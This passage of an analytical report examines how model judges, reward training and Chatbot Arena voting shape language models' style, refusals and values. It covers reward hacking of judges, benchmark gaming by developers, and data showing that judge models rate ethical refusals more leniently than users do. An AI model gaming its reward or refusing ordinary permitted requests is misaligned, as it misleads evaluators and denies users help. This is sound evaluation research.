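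In *Arena Learning*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024) used a judge in all three ways. The team, from Microsoft and two Chinese research institutions, built a simulated version of Chatbot Arena in which Meta's Llama-3-70B replaced the human voters. Llama-3-70B graded both answers to each request from 1 to 10, then graded them again in the opposite order. The model in training, Mistral-7B, competed with Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B, Command R+ from the Canadian company Cohere, and the open model OpenChat-3.5. When Mistral-7B lost, the team trained it to imitate the winning answer.

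To find out how much the judge's choices contributed, the researchers compared several ways of selecting training examples from the same pool of 30,000:

| Training examples | Rating in the simulated arena | MT-Bench grade |
|---|---|---|
| None of the pool (starting model) | 871 | 6.41 |
| 10,000 chosen at random | 1072 | 6.77 |
| All 30,000 | 1079 | 6.88 |
| 10,000 chosen for complexity | 1096 | 7.12 |
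| 10,000 chosen with the judge | 1108 | 7.23 |

Most of the rise in the arena rating came from adding more examples, regardless of how they were selected. Examples selected by the judge raised the rating 36 points more than a random selection did, which corresponds to winning about 55% of direct comparisons. Some of those points could reflect the judge's preferences, since the same Llama judge also determined the arena ratings. But the MT-Bench grade, for which GPT-4 is the standard judge, also rose more than with a random selection. Luo and colleagues attribute the advantage to the judge's ability to find requests the model handled badly, which would be useful even if the judge had no stylistic preferences.

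The choice of competitors mattered more. The model reached 1015 when it learned only from comparisons with Qwen1.5-72B, 1028 when it learned only from those with Command R+, and 1117 when it learned from comparisons with all three competitors. So a French model learned from the answers of a Chinese and a Canadian model because an American model had rated those answers highly. If many developers did this, their models could become more alike from being trained on one another's best answers.

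Chinese developers also filter data with model judges. According to *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), Moonshot AI had a judge check simulated sessions in which its model used software tools, and kept only those that met written criteria for success. A criterion such as completing a booking depends little on the judge's taste in prose.

### Training on the verdicts

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a request, a judge or reward model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more probable. DeepSeek's method compares each answer with the others in its group:

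advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose a judge grades four equally accurate answers 5, 6, 6 and 9. The mean is 6.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. If only the last answer has headings, training makes headings more likely. A judge that gave every answer one point more would produce the same advantages, so training here depends on which answers the judge prefers, not on how generous it is.

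The reward can be the same kind of grade that MT-Bench uses. One of the methods tested in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a model grade each answer from 1 to 10, rescales the grade to between 0 and 1, and uses it as the reward. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B gives a reward of 1 if an answer agrees with a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't.

Developers usually limit how far this training can go. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) gives the standard objective, which is to maximize

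average reward − β × drift

Drift measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the penalty for it. In the optimal model, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, this raises the average reward by 1/β and shifts a trait whose correlation with reward is r by r/β standard deviations. With r = 0.3 and β = 0.4, the value Luo and colleagues used, the shift is 0.75 standard deviations, compared with 0.46 for keeping the best of ten answers. This comparison is rough because training may stop well short of the optimum and real rewards have other scales.

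Luo and colleagues also trained a model on the judge's verdicts. In the first round, imitating winning answers raised the model's arena rating from 871 to 1117. Training the model to prefer winning answers to losing ones then raised the rating to 1187, and reinforcement learning with a reward model built from those verdicts raised it to 1214. Imitation produced the largest gain, but it also let a small model learn from much larger ones, so the figures don't isolate the judge's influence.

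| Test | Scored by | Before | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arena | Llama-3-70B | 871 | 1274 |
| MT-Bench | A GPT-4 model | 6.41 | 8.16 |
| Arena-Hard | A GPT-4 model | 5.2% | 31.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | A GPT-4 model | 8.2% | 34.2% |
| MMLU | An answer key | 54.4% | 65.7% |

The model can't have earned the MMLU gain with better formatting, so at least some of the improvement was in ability.

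*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes an experiment that isolates the effect of the reward more clearly. The researchers trained three copies of Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B on requests without checkable answers, each with a different source of rewards. Two copies were scored by ready-made reward models, and the third by Qwen3-8B itself, prompted to act as a judge. The table shows the resulting win rates.

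| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Same, corrected for length | Arena-Hard 2.0, hard requests | Arena-Hard 2.0, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65.1% | 63.1% | 22.4% | 33.3% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 71.2% | 70.9% | 25.4% | 57.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 72.3% | 68.6% | 26.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1% | 71.4% | 32.7% | 61.9% |

Scores rose by 18 to 29 points on creative writing but by only 3 to 10 on hard requests. We would expect this if the reward mainly changed how the model wrote, though the model may also have become a better writer. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 12 points, or by 8.3 after correcting for length, so nearly a third of that gain seems to come from longer answers.

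None of the three reward sources is the standard judge for either benchmark. A developer can therefore greatly raise a model's score on a judged benchmark without training on the judge's verdicts, even if the model is small and grades its own outputs.

### The judges behind Chinese models

The three Chinese developers that have described their training rewards in most detail say they relied mainly on their own models. For DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek used fixed rules wherever it could check an answer, as in mathematics and programming, and its own reward model for requests such as creative writing. The preference data for this reward model included the reasoning behind each reward, which DeepSeek said helped keep DeepSeek-V3 from exploiting flaws in the scoring.

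DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 vote on its own answers using constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic in which a model judges answers by written principles. DeepSeek said the votes considerably improved the model's results in subjective evaluations, and that adding principles could steer the model in the direction those principles described. It gave no figures for the effect.

A developer that trains this way no longer needs GPT-4 as a judge and can write the principles itself, which weakens the case that a leaderboard is the source of common values. But DeepSeek-V3's preferences may still not be independent, because its votes reflect whatever it learned in earlier training, and preference leakage can survive in second-hand data.

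Alibaba trained Qwen3, the successor to Qwen2.5, with several kinds of reward. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), its general training covered more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. Alibaba used rules to check things like format, and Qwen2.5-72B to grade some answers against a reference answer. For open-ended requests, it used a reward model trained on human preferences and said it aimed to improve "helpfulness, engagement, and style".

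Comparing Qwen3-32B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B shows where scores rose:

| Test | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 81.2% | 92.8% |
| AlignBench | 7.89 | 8.58 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 61.8 | 78.3 |
| MMLU-Redux (a corrected MMLU) | 86.8% | 85.7% |
| C-Eval | 84.7% | 83.3% |
| Recent programming problems | 30.7% | 31.3% |
| Competition mathematics problems | 83.6% | 88.6% |

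The two knowledge tests, MMLU-Redux and C-Eval, fell slightly while Arena-Hard and the writing test rose sharply. The new model was also better at mathematics, and its Codeforces rating rose from 859 to 1353, so the higher judged scores needn't come from style alone. If part of the gain comes from style, Alibaba produced that style using human preferences and a Qwen judge, and GPT-4-based benchmarks then gave the model higher scores for it.

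Alibaba trained six smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its two largest ones instead of repeating the whole training process for each. One of the six, Qwen3-14B, scored 91.7% on Arena-Hard with reasoning switched on, close to Qwen3-32B's 93.8%. A style that developers train into one large model can therefore spread to the rest of its family without further use of an AI judge.

Moonshot went furthest in making a model its own judge. Kimi K2 compares pairs of its own answers using three sets of written criteria, or rubrics. According to *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, the core rubrics represent the assistant's fundamental values, a second set is meant to prevent the model from gaming the reward, and Moonshot's data team wrote a third for particular situations. Kimi K2 can still weigh most of these rubrics against its existing tendencies. Moonshot keeps updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers,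 hoping this will also improve its judgment on tasks without them.

Some of these rules discourage answers that model judges usually score highly, so a developer that writes its own rubrics can reject habits that leaderboards reward. A tutorial from the American cloud company DigitalOcean lists clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity among Kimi's core values, along with a rule against opening an answer with praise. The Llama variant that scored so well with Feuer and colleagues' judges would have broken that rule. Moonshot also cut off and penalized answers that exceeded a length limit.

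Moonshot first trained Kimi K2 as a judge on a mixture of its own and open-source preference data. If another company's model supplied some of the judgments in the open-source data, Kimi K2 may have learned some of that model's preferences.

### The allegation about Claude

Anthropic has alleged that DeepSeek also used an American model, Claude, as a grader. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Most of the accusation concerns distillation, or training one model on another's output. But Anthropic says DeepSeek's requests included grading tasks with rubrics, which made Claude work as a reward model for reinforcement learning. It does not make this claim about Moonshot or MiniMax.

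Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers using data about their requests. The announcement describes this evidence but doesn't include the underlying records, so readers can't check the attribution. Anthropic competes with these companies and used the announcement to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. It also acknowledges that distillation is common and legitimate when, for example, a company makes a smaller version of its own model. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation for *Fortune*, described it as part of a long dispute over what separates fraud from standard industry practice.

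The number of verdicts is unclear. Anthropic attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, but these also included requests for reasoning and for "censorship-safe" answers to politically sensitive questions. If a large share were grading tasks, they could have had a real effect, since the sentence-level reward model was trained on only 64,000 requests with two answers each.

If the allegation is true, DeepSeek trained on Claude's judgments, which would have influenced its model far more directly than leaderboard scores. But the leaderboards in DeepSeek's published results used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, not Claude. The rubrics would also have limited Claude's influence, especially if DeepSeek wrote them. The allegation is therefore better evidence that American judges shape Chinese models than that shared benchmarks cause Chinese and American models to have a common style and values.

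### Whether gains carry over to another judge

If a developer tunes a model to one judge and a second judge rates the result just as highly, the model has probably learned something more general than the first judge's quirks. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions from Swiss law exams. The study changed only the answering models' instructions, not their weights.

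The two judges were Qwen3-32B, a lenient grader, and DeepSeek-V3, a stricter one. In each of six rounds, the answering model examined questions on which new instructions had lowered its score, then criticized and rewrote the instructions. The researchers kept the best version and tested it with both judges on 2,541 other questions. The table shows gains in points out of 100 over the exam benchmark's original instructions.

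| Answering model | Tuned to Qwen, graded by Qwen | Tuned to Qwen, graded by DeepSeek | Tuned to DeepSeek, graded by DeepSeek | Tuned to DeepSeek, graded by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | +5.45 | +7.17 | +3.40 | +2.31 |
| GPT-oss-120B | +6.51 | +3.92 | +4.72 | +3.21 |
| Qwen3-32B | +4.20 | +3.50 | +2.79 | +1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | +6.74 | +12.06 | +5.97 | +5.77 |

Instructions tuned to one grader also raised scores from the other, but those tuned to Qwen generally transferred better. With DeepSeek-V3 as the grader, three of the four models did better with instructions tuned to Qwen than with those tuned to DeepSeek-V3 itself. With Qwen as the grader, instructions tuned to DeepSeek-V3 produced between 24% and 86% of the gain from those tuned to Qwen. The smallest gain, one point, is barely distinguishable from chance.

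Elganayni and colleagues explain the difference by the kind of criticism each judge gave. Qwen's criticism was mostly about omissions, which led to general advice on structure. One set of instructions called for an overview, key questions, the legal basis, theory, analysis and a conclusion. DeepSeek-V3's criticism was mostly about things that shouldn't have been there, which led to prohibitions, some so specific that they named individual articles of the Swiss criminal code. An orderly structure scored well with both judges, while a rule about defamation helped with only a few questions.

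The structure may have improved the legal reasoning, or both judges may just score orderly answers higher. All the scores came from model judges, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right. Both judges were Chinese models, so it also doesn't show how well the gains would carry over to GPT-4. Luo and colleagues' results are more relevant to that question. Training with a Llama judge raised their model's scores on three benchmarks judged by GPT-4, although the model also became more capable.

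Raising the grades from several judges at once was harder. When the researchers tuned instructions for Qwen3-32B to raise the lowest of three grades, from GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, that score rose by only 0.79 points. The grade from Qwen3-32B rose by 0.99, while the grade from DeepSeek-V3 fell by 0.78.

The legal experiment also shows that a developer can raise a judged score by several points without changing the model. Researchers have obtained very high judged scores with answers that had no useful content, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a model has absorbed the judge's values.

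## Chatbot Arena, where people are the judges

Developers who compete on Chatbot Arena have to please human voters, so the ranking could make Chinese and American models more alike without passing on any model's preferences. If visitors vote for long, cheerful answers, developers in both countries have a reason to produce them, whether or not they have used GPT-4 as a judge. Unlike tuning to a GPT-4 judge, this should bring all the models, including OpenAI's, closer to what voters like.

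### The voters and their requests

Little is known about the voters. Bansal and Maini (2025) complain in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that outsiders can't see their demographics or education. Most seem to be occasional visitors, since the average user had cast fewer than three votes by January 2024, according to figures from Chiang and colleagues.

The language of a request is a rough guide to where the voter lives, since a programmer in Beijing may well write in English. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the share of non-English requests rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian grew from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese made up 5% to 7% in 2023, jumped to 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a separate Chinese ranking, and was back at 6.2% in January 2025. A Chinese company that tuned a model to the overall ranking was therefore mostly trying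 to please people who wrote in English.

The requests are also an unrepresentative sample of what people want from a model. Many visitors are software developers, who like puzzles, mathematics and trick questions such as how many r's there are in "strawberry". One released set of 33,000 conversations has dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. Visitors also repeat their own requests and each other's. Of the requests that reached one company's models in December 2024, 7.3% were sent again word for word in January, so a company that has one month's requests can partly prepare its models for the next month's votes.

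### Style control

In August 2024, the organisers tried to separate what voters think of an answer's content from what they think of its presentation. They were responding to a puzzle. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top, while Claude ranked lower than its reputation suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which works much like AlpacaEval's correction for length but uses human votes:

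1. For each pair of answers, count the length, the headings, the bold passages and the lists.
2. Express each difference as a proportion, (A − B) / (A + B), and normalize it so that the four features are comparable. Twenty extra tokens (text fragments) hardly matter between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where the proportion is 0.02. Between answers of 20 and 40 tokens it is 0.33.
3. Add the four normalized differences, z₁ to z₄, to the regression that produces the ratings.
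4. Estimate the models' strengths, β, and the style effects, γ, from all the votes together, then rank the models by β alone.

The regression in step 3 is

P(A wins) = logistic[(β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄]

The coefficient for length was 0.249. If normalizing means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival wins 56% of the time. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold type were only 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019, and raising all three by one standard deviation gives a win rate of just 52%. Leaving out length raises the coefficient for lists to 0.111, largely because longer answers contain more lists. Arena's voters therefore seem more like Soumik's two annotators, who only slightly preferred markdown, than like the Gemini and Claude judges he tested.

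The correction still reordered the ranking. The second pair of columns covers only hard requests, a category the site ranks separately.

| Model | Developer | All requests: before | After | Hard requests: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | OpenAI | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
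| GPT-4-Turbo-1106 | OpenAI | 16 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | xAI | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | DeepSeek | – | – | 16 | 14 |

Several models shared sixth place, so a small change in rating could move a model many places in the ranking. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was the only Chinese model in the published comparison, and it rose slightly. The models that had gained most from presentation were American.

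OpenAI's models moved in both directions, which makes it unlikely that voters were rewarding a single OpenAI style. GPT-4-Turbo-1106, which DeepSeek later used to grade DeepSeek-V3, rose five places, so its answers were probably shorter and plainer than its rivals' by mid-2024. By then, imitating this judge's style was a somewhat different aim from pleasing Arena's voters.

Style control adjusts only for the features it measures. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined comparisons released by LMSYS and noted that GPT-4o-mini used distinctive lists and line breaks, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused rather too many requests. Controlling for the four features can't correct for refusals. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added controls for the number of emoji and for sentiment, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, because recent models had become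 more emotionally expressive.

The correction may also remove too much. LMSYS warned that the analysis is observational and that other factors could affect both length and quality. For example, an answer that explains its reasoning step by step will be longer and may also be more accurate. If voters prefer it for its accuracy, the regression will attribute some of that preference to length.

### Llama 4 Maverick

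The best-known example of a model tuned to appeal to Arena voters is an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. It took second place in April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. After complaints, the organisers released more than 2,000 of its comparisons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), they said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

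Meta had partly disclosed this. Its launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, credited the rating of 1417 to an "experimental chat version". According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the Arena did not specifically forbid customized versions, but Meta didn't say that the result differed from the freely available model's. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained on test sets.

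When the organisers tested the standard version, it came 32nd. Style control had moved the experimental version down only from second to fifth, so length and formatting probably explain just part of the difference between the two versions. The rest could come from tone and emoticons, or from better answers.

This case is strong evidence that an American developer aimed at the Arena. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's tables did not give equally strong evidence that those companies aimed at the judged benchmarks. The case is weaker evidence that the Arena changes the models people use, because the version people downloaded was not the one voters liked.

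### Private testing

Maverick was one of many versions Meta tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* comes from researchers at several universities and at Cohere, a Canadian company that competes on the Arena. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,864 comparisons from the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 unreleased Meta models on the main ranking in the run-up to Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images. A developer could test such versions privately and publish only the best version's score.

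How much this raises a score depends on how much the versions differ. If n versions have true ratings with a standard deviation of σ_true, and the limited number of votes adds an error of σ_noise, then

expected gain = M(n) × √(σ_true² + σ_noise²)

where M(n) is the same expected maximum as in the formula for choosing among checkpoints. After 3,000 votes, σ_noise is about 6.3 points. Fifty identical copies would therefore yield a gain of about 14 points through luck alone. If the versions' true ratings also differed by 20 points, the gain would be about 47. (*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7 and 56, because it uses an approximation that runs high for small n.)

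The paper's headline figure is larger, but it conflicts with figures elsewhere in the paper. In a summary box, testing ten versions raises the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text and an appendix, testing twenty raises it by about 50. By the formula, the first result requires a total standard deviation of 65 points and the second requires 27.

The researchers also ran two small tests on the real site. Two identical copies of a Cohere model received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model received 1097 and 1059. Two random draws would differ by about 30 points on average if the standard deviation were 27, and by about 73 if it were 65, so the 38-point gap fits a standard deviation of 27 better. One pair is very weak evidence, though, and the margins of error overlap.

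Picking the top-scoring version of a model can make models more alike only if the versions really differ. A score that is high by luck misleads readers of the ranking but doesn't change the model. If a developer picks the best of 27 versions that do differ, the earlier formula predicts that a trait with a correlation of 0.3 with the rating will shift by about 0.6 standard deviations.

### Training on Arena data

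Developers also receive the requests that visitors send to their models and can train on them. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Bansal and Maini say that Google's Gemma models were among those trained on released Arena conversations to raise their ratings.

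To measure the benefit, *The Leaderboard Illusion* trained three copies of a small Cohere model on the same number of examples, but varied the share that came from Arena comparisons. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers to the Arena-Hard requests against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of training examples from the Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard requests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
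| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the knowledge score fell slightly. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar pattern with LLaMA-7B. The gain may not have been all style, because the model was also trained on the kind of technical requests that Arena-Hard contains, and MMLU doesn't measure how well a model answers those.

Such training could make models alike in two ways. Developers who train on the same requests will prepare their models for the same tasks. If they also train on the answers, which come from other developers' models, they may copy those models' habits directly. The votes would then only help them choose which answers to copy.

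### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of these findings. It points out that the researchers chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily, and that the size of the gain depends on it. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. This is close to the 14 points the formula gives for identical copies. The response is right that new votes shrink a gain due to luck, but they don't remove the gain from choosing among versions that really differ.

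LMArena replies that any larger boost must come from a substantially better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking's accuracy, but LMArena also concedes that developers use the votes to decide which version to release, which matters most for the likeness of models. Whether the chosen version is better or merely more agreeable depends on what voters reward, and style control had already shown that they reward length.

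LMArena also objects, correctly, that the training experiment used Arena-Hard, which relies on a model judge instead of human votes. The reported gain of 112% therefore does not measure how the same training would change an Arena rating. The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. LMArena counts them as 40.9% of the Arena and accuses the researchers of reporting only 8.8%. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and a separate 29.7% for open-weight ones, for a total of 38.6%.

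On fairness, LMArena says its testing policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer may submit as many versions as the site can handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. LMArena's earlier response on social media disappointed Willison, who thought it avoided the main problem. He argued that the Arena gives companies a strong incentive to game it if they can submit dozens of models and publish only the best score.

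### Chinese and American developers on the Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also shows how much access each developer had in early 2025. The last column gives the largest share of a day's comparisons that any one of the developer's models took part in.

| Developer | Country | Private versions found | Public models | Highest daily share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | United States | 10 | 15 | 34.2% |
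| OpenAI | United States | 3 | 9 | 34.0% |
| xAI | United States | 1 | 4 | 22.0% |
| Meta | United States | 43 | 3 | 17.9% |
| Anthropic | United States | 0 | 5 | 16.2% |
| Alibaba | China | 1 | 5 | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek | China | 0 | 3 | 13.2% |
| Tencent | China | 0 | 4 | 10.4% |
| Zhipu AI | China | 0 | 1 | 7.4% |
| StepFun | China | 1 | 1 | 5.7% |

The Chinese companies had less access than the largest American ones, but Alibaba and Anthropic had nearly equal access. The daily shares come from samples of only 100 to 204 comparisons, so small differences mean little. The counts of private versions are also uncertain, because the developers of 14 models were not identified and the period included Meta's big launch.

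Access to the requests also depends on how a company offers its model. A company that serves its model through its own API sees every request the Arena sends to it. If a third party hosts the model, as is common for downloadable models, the developer may have to rely on public data or ask for 20% of the conversations involving its model. This probably put some Chinese developers at a disadvantage, along with American developers of open models.

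If models are alike because developers use the Arena, these figures suggest that its influence was strongest on Meta and Google. The Chinese companies could still have been affected indirectly, by training on released Arena conversations or imitating the top-ranked models.

Chinese developers had reasons to want a high rank. In February 2025, *Another Chinese AI model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, enters global top 10* (2025), published in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reported that Alibaba's model had overtaken DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ranked first in mathematics and programming. The article treated this vote on an American website as evidence of national success. It quoted a Tsinghua University professor who said China had become a force nobody could overlook, and it contrasted the result with Australia's ban on DeepSeek in government systems.

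None of this shows that Alibaba tuned Qwen2.5-Max to the voters. The newspaper stressed the model's technical results, which should depend less on presentation. But Alibaba had an unreleased Qwen model on the Arena in the same months, so it was probably using the site for testing as well as publicity. The site has since grown from a university project into a separate organisation, and its copyright notice in 2026 carried the name Arena Intelligence.

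### The crowd's taste in judged benchmarks

The Arena and the judged benchmarks are related targets. Arena-Hard's and AlpacaEval's rankings were both checked against those of Arena voters, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* uses Arena-Hard as a substitute for the Arena, citing a correlation of 98.6% between the two. A judged benchmark that predicts the votes better is likely to reproduce more of the voters' taste.

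A model's judged score therefore depends on at least three factors: the quality of its answers, their fit with the crowd's taste, and their fit with tastes the judge has but the crowd doesn't. Suppose a developer adds a friendly opening to every answer and the model's Arena-Hard score rises by five points. If Arena voters also like friendly openings, GPT-4 may just have predicted their preference correctly. Only the third factor would spread a taste peculiar to GPT-4.

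DeepSeek-V3's 18-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AlpacaEval may also be partly due to style. An earlier version of that Claude model rose in the Arena ranking when style was controlled for, so voters had been marking it down for its presentation. GPT-4-Turbo, AlpacaEval's judge, may have marked Claude down because it had similar preferences, although AlpacaEval's correction should have removed any effect of length.

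Researchers can separate a judge's preferences from the crowd's by giving the same answers to different judges. Bansal and Maini trained two copies of a Mistral model, one on 10,000 answers from GPT-4o and the other on 10,000 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o and Claude had almost the same Arena rating. Each then compared the two copies' answers to 805 AlpacaEval requests. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude chose that same copy 39.1% of the time. Both judges saw the same answers, so the gap of nearly 12 points must come from the judges. Without human votes on those answers, the comparison can't show which judge was closer to the crowd.

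## Moral, political and refusal norms in the benchmarks

GPT-4o and Claude can disagree about which of two models writes better without disagreeing on moral questions. Shared benchmarks could spread values only if they gave developers a reason to change what their models say about topics like abortion or immigration, or which requests they decline. A benchmark could do this directly, by including such requests and scoring some positions above others, or indirectly, if a high-scoring style tends to come with certain positions.

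### How often the tests raise a normative question

These benchmarks seem to have limited scope to shape models' values directly. MT-Bench has no category for moral or political questions, Arena-Hard's filter favours technical problems, and AlpacaEval consists mostly of everyday requests.

Arena conversations give a rough idea of how often ordinary use brings up ethics. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) sorted the roughly 100,000 answers in 49,938 Arena comparisons. In 2,655 answers the model declined on ethical grounds, and in another 1,235 it complied but added an ethical caveat, about 4% in total. The share of requests that touch on values is probably higher, because a model can take a political position without adding a caveat. That share should be lower on Arena-Hard because of its filter.

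If 20 of Arena-Hard's 500 requests (4%) raised an ethical question, and adopting the judge's norms turned five losses into wins, a model's win rate would rise by one point. DeepSeek's coding model scored 23 points higher than its general model on the same test, so a developer who wants a higher score can gain much more from other improvements than from changing a model's ethical norms.

The indirect route doesn't need any normative requests in the test. Suppose a judge is indifferent to politics but likes a diplomatic tone, and that diplomatic answers also tend to avoid taking sides. Let r be the correlation between tone and score, and ρ the correlation between tone and neutrality. If a developer keeps the best of n answers, and the score is related to neutrality only through tone, then

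expected shift in neutrality = ρ × r × M(n)

where M(n) is the expected maximum used earlier for choosing among checkpoints. With r = 0.3, ρ = 0.2 and ten answers, the tone shifts by 0.46 standard deviations but neutrality by only 0.09. The formula also covers only the kinds of request that the judge scored. A model that has learned to give diplomatic advice about databases would still have to carry the habit over to questions about abortion.

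### Exams with answer keys

Benchmarks with answer keys have more openly normative content. MMLU includes questions about everyday moral scenarios, and the Chinese exam C-Eval has subjects on Marxism and Mao Zedong Thought. A developer who wants full marks on both exams has to teach a model both sets of expected answers.

A model can know the expected answer without holding the value behind it, just as an atheist can pass an exam on Catholic doctrine. Qwen2.5-72B's high total scores on both exams don't show how it did on the moral and political questions, but a model that does well on both exams is presumably learning the answers each examiner expects.

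A training experiment supports this distinction. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on ordinary example conversations, which changed the models' positions on immigration and other disputed topics, sometimes by a lot. The researchers saw no decline in scores on MMLU or three other answer-key tests. If a model's position on immigration can change without lowering its scores, a developer who looks only at the scores has no reason to prefer one position to another.

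An answer key might still shape values if developers trained their models on large amounts of text that states the expected answers as true. C-Eval would then work against homogenization by making the models that aim at it less like those that don't.

### How judges and users score refusals

Refusal is the normative behaviour researchers have measured best. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* distinguishes ethical refusals ("I can't help with that because it may be harmful") from technical ones ("I don't have access to real-time data"). Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a small classifier on them that was right 88% of the time, and used it to label the rest. He then gave the Arena comparisons to GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, with Zheng and colleagues' judging instructions, and compared the models' verdicts with the original votes.

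Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons when Arena's visitors voted, 31% when GPT-4o judged and 27% when Llama judged. Pasch calls this gap a moderation bias. The raw win rates exaggerate the gap because visitors called 41% of these comparisons a tie, compared with 19% for GPT-4o and 15% for Llama. A judge that calls fewer ties will give more wins to both sides. The table therefore counts each tie as half a win, using Pasch's rounded figures.

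| Type of answer | Arena users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 51.5% | 50.5% | 51.5% |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 52.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Answer with a technical caveat | 45.5% | 47.5% | 45.5% |
| Ethical refusal | 28.5% | 40.5% | 34.5% |
| Technical refusal | 35.5% | 34.0% | 28.5% |

Counted this way, ethical refusals score 12 points higher with GPT-4o as judge than with the visitors, and 6 points higher with Llama. Technical refusals score no higher with either model. The difference for ethical refusals remains in a regression that controls for the answer's length, its similarity to the request, and whether the opponent refused. In that analysis, an ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with visitors, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. A technical refusal lowers it by 20 points with visitors, 29 with Llama and 20 with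 GPT-4o.

Pasch suspects that the judges' safety training makes them treat an ethical refusal as a sign of good behaviour, but he didn't test this. The gap could also arise because voters on Chatbot Arena are rating answers to their own requests. Someone whose request is refused is likely to be annoyed, whereas a model judge didn't make the request, and a human who hadn't made it might agree with the judge. Pasch's earlier study, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), gives this explanation some support. Ethical refusals won only 4% of comparisons with ordinary answers, but users were more forgiving when the request was highly sensitive, for instance because it involved illegal content, or when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked.

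The judges treat refusals on ethical grounds leniently, and these are also the usual type. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), most models gave ethical reasons when they refused, which put the blame on the user. The study used GPT-5.5 to classify 3,200 pairs of requests and answers, after checking its labels against human annotations of 100 pairs.

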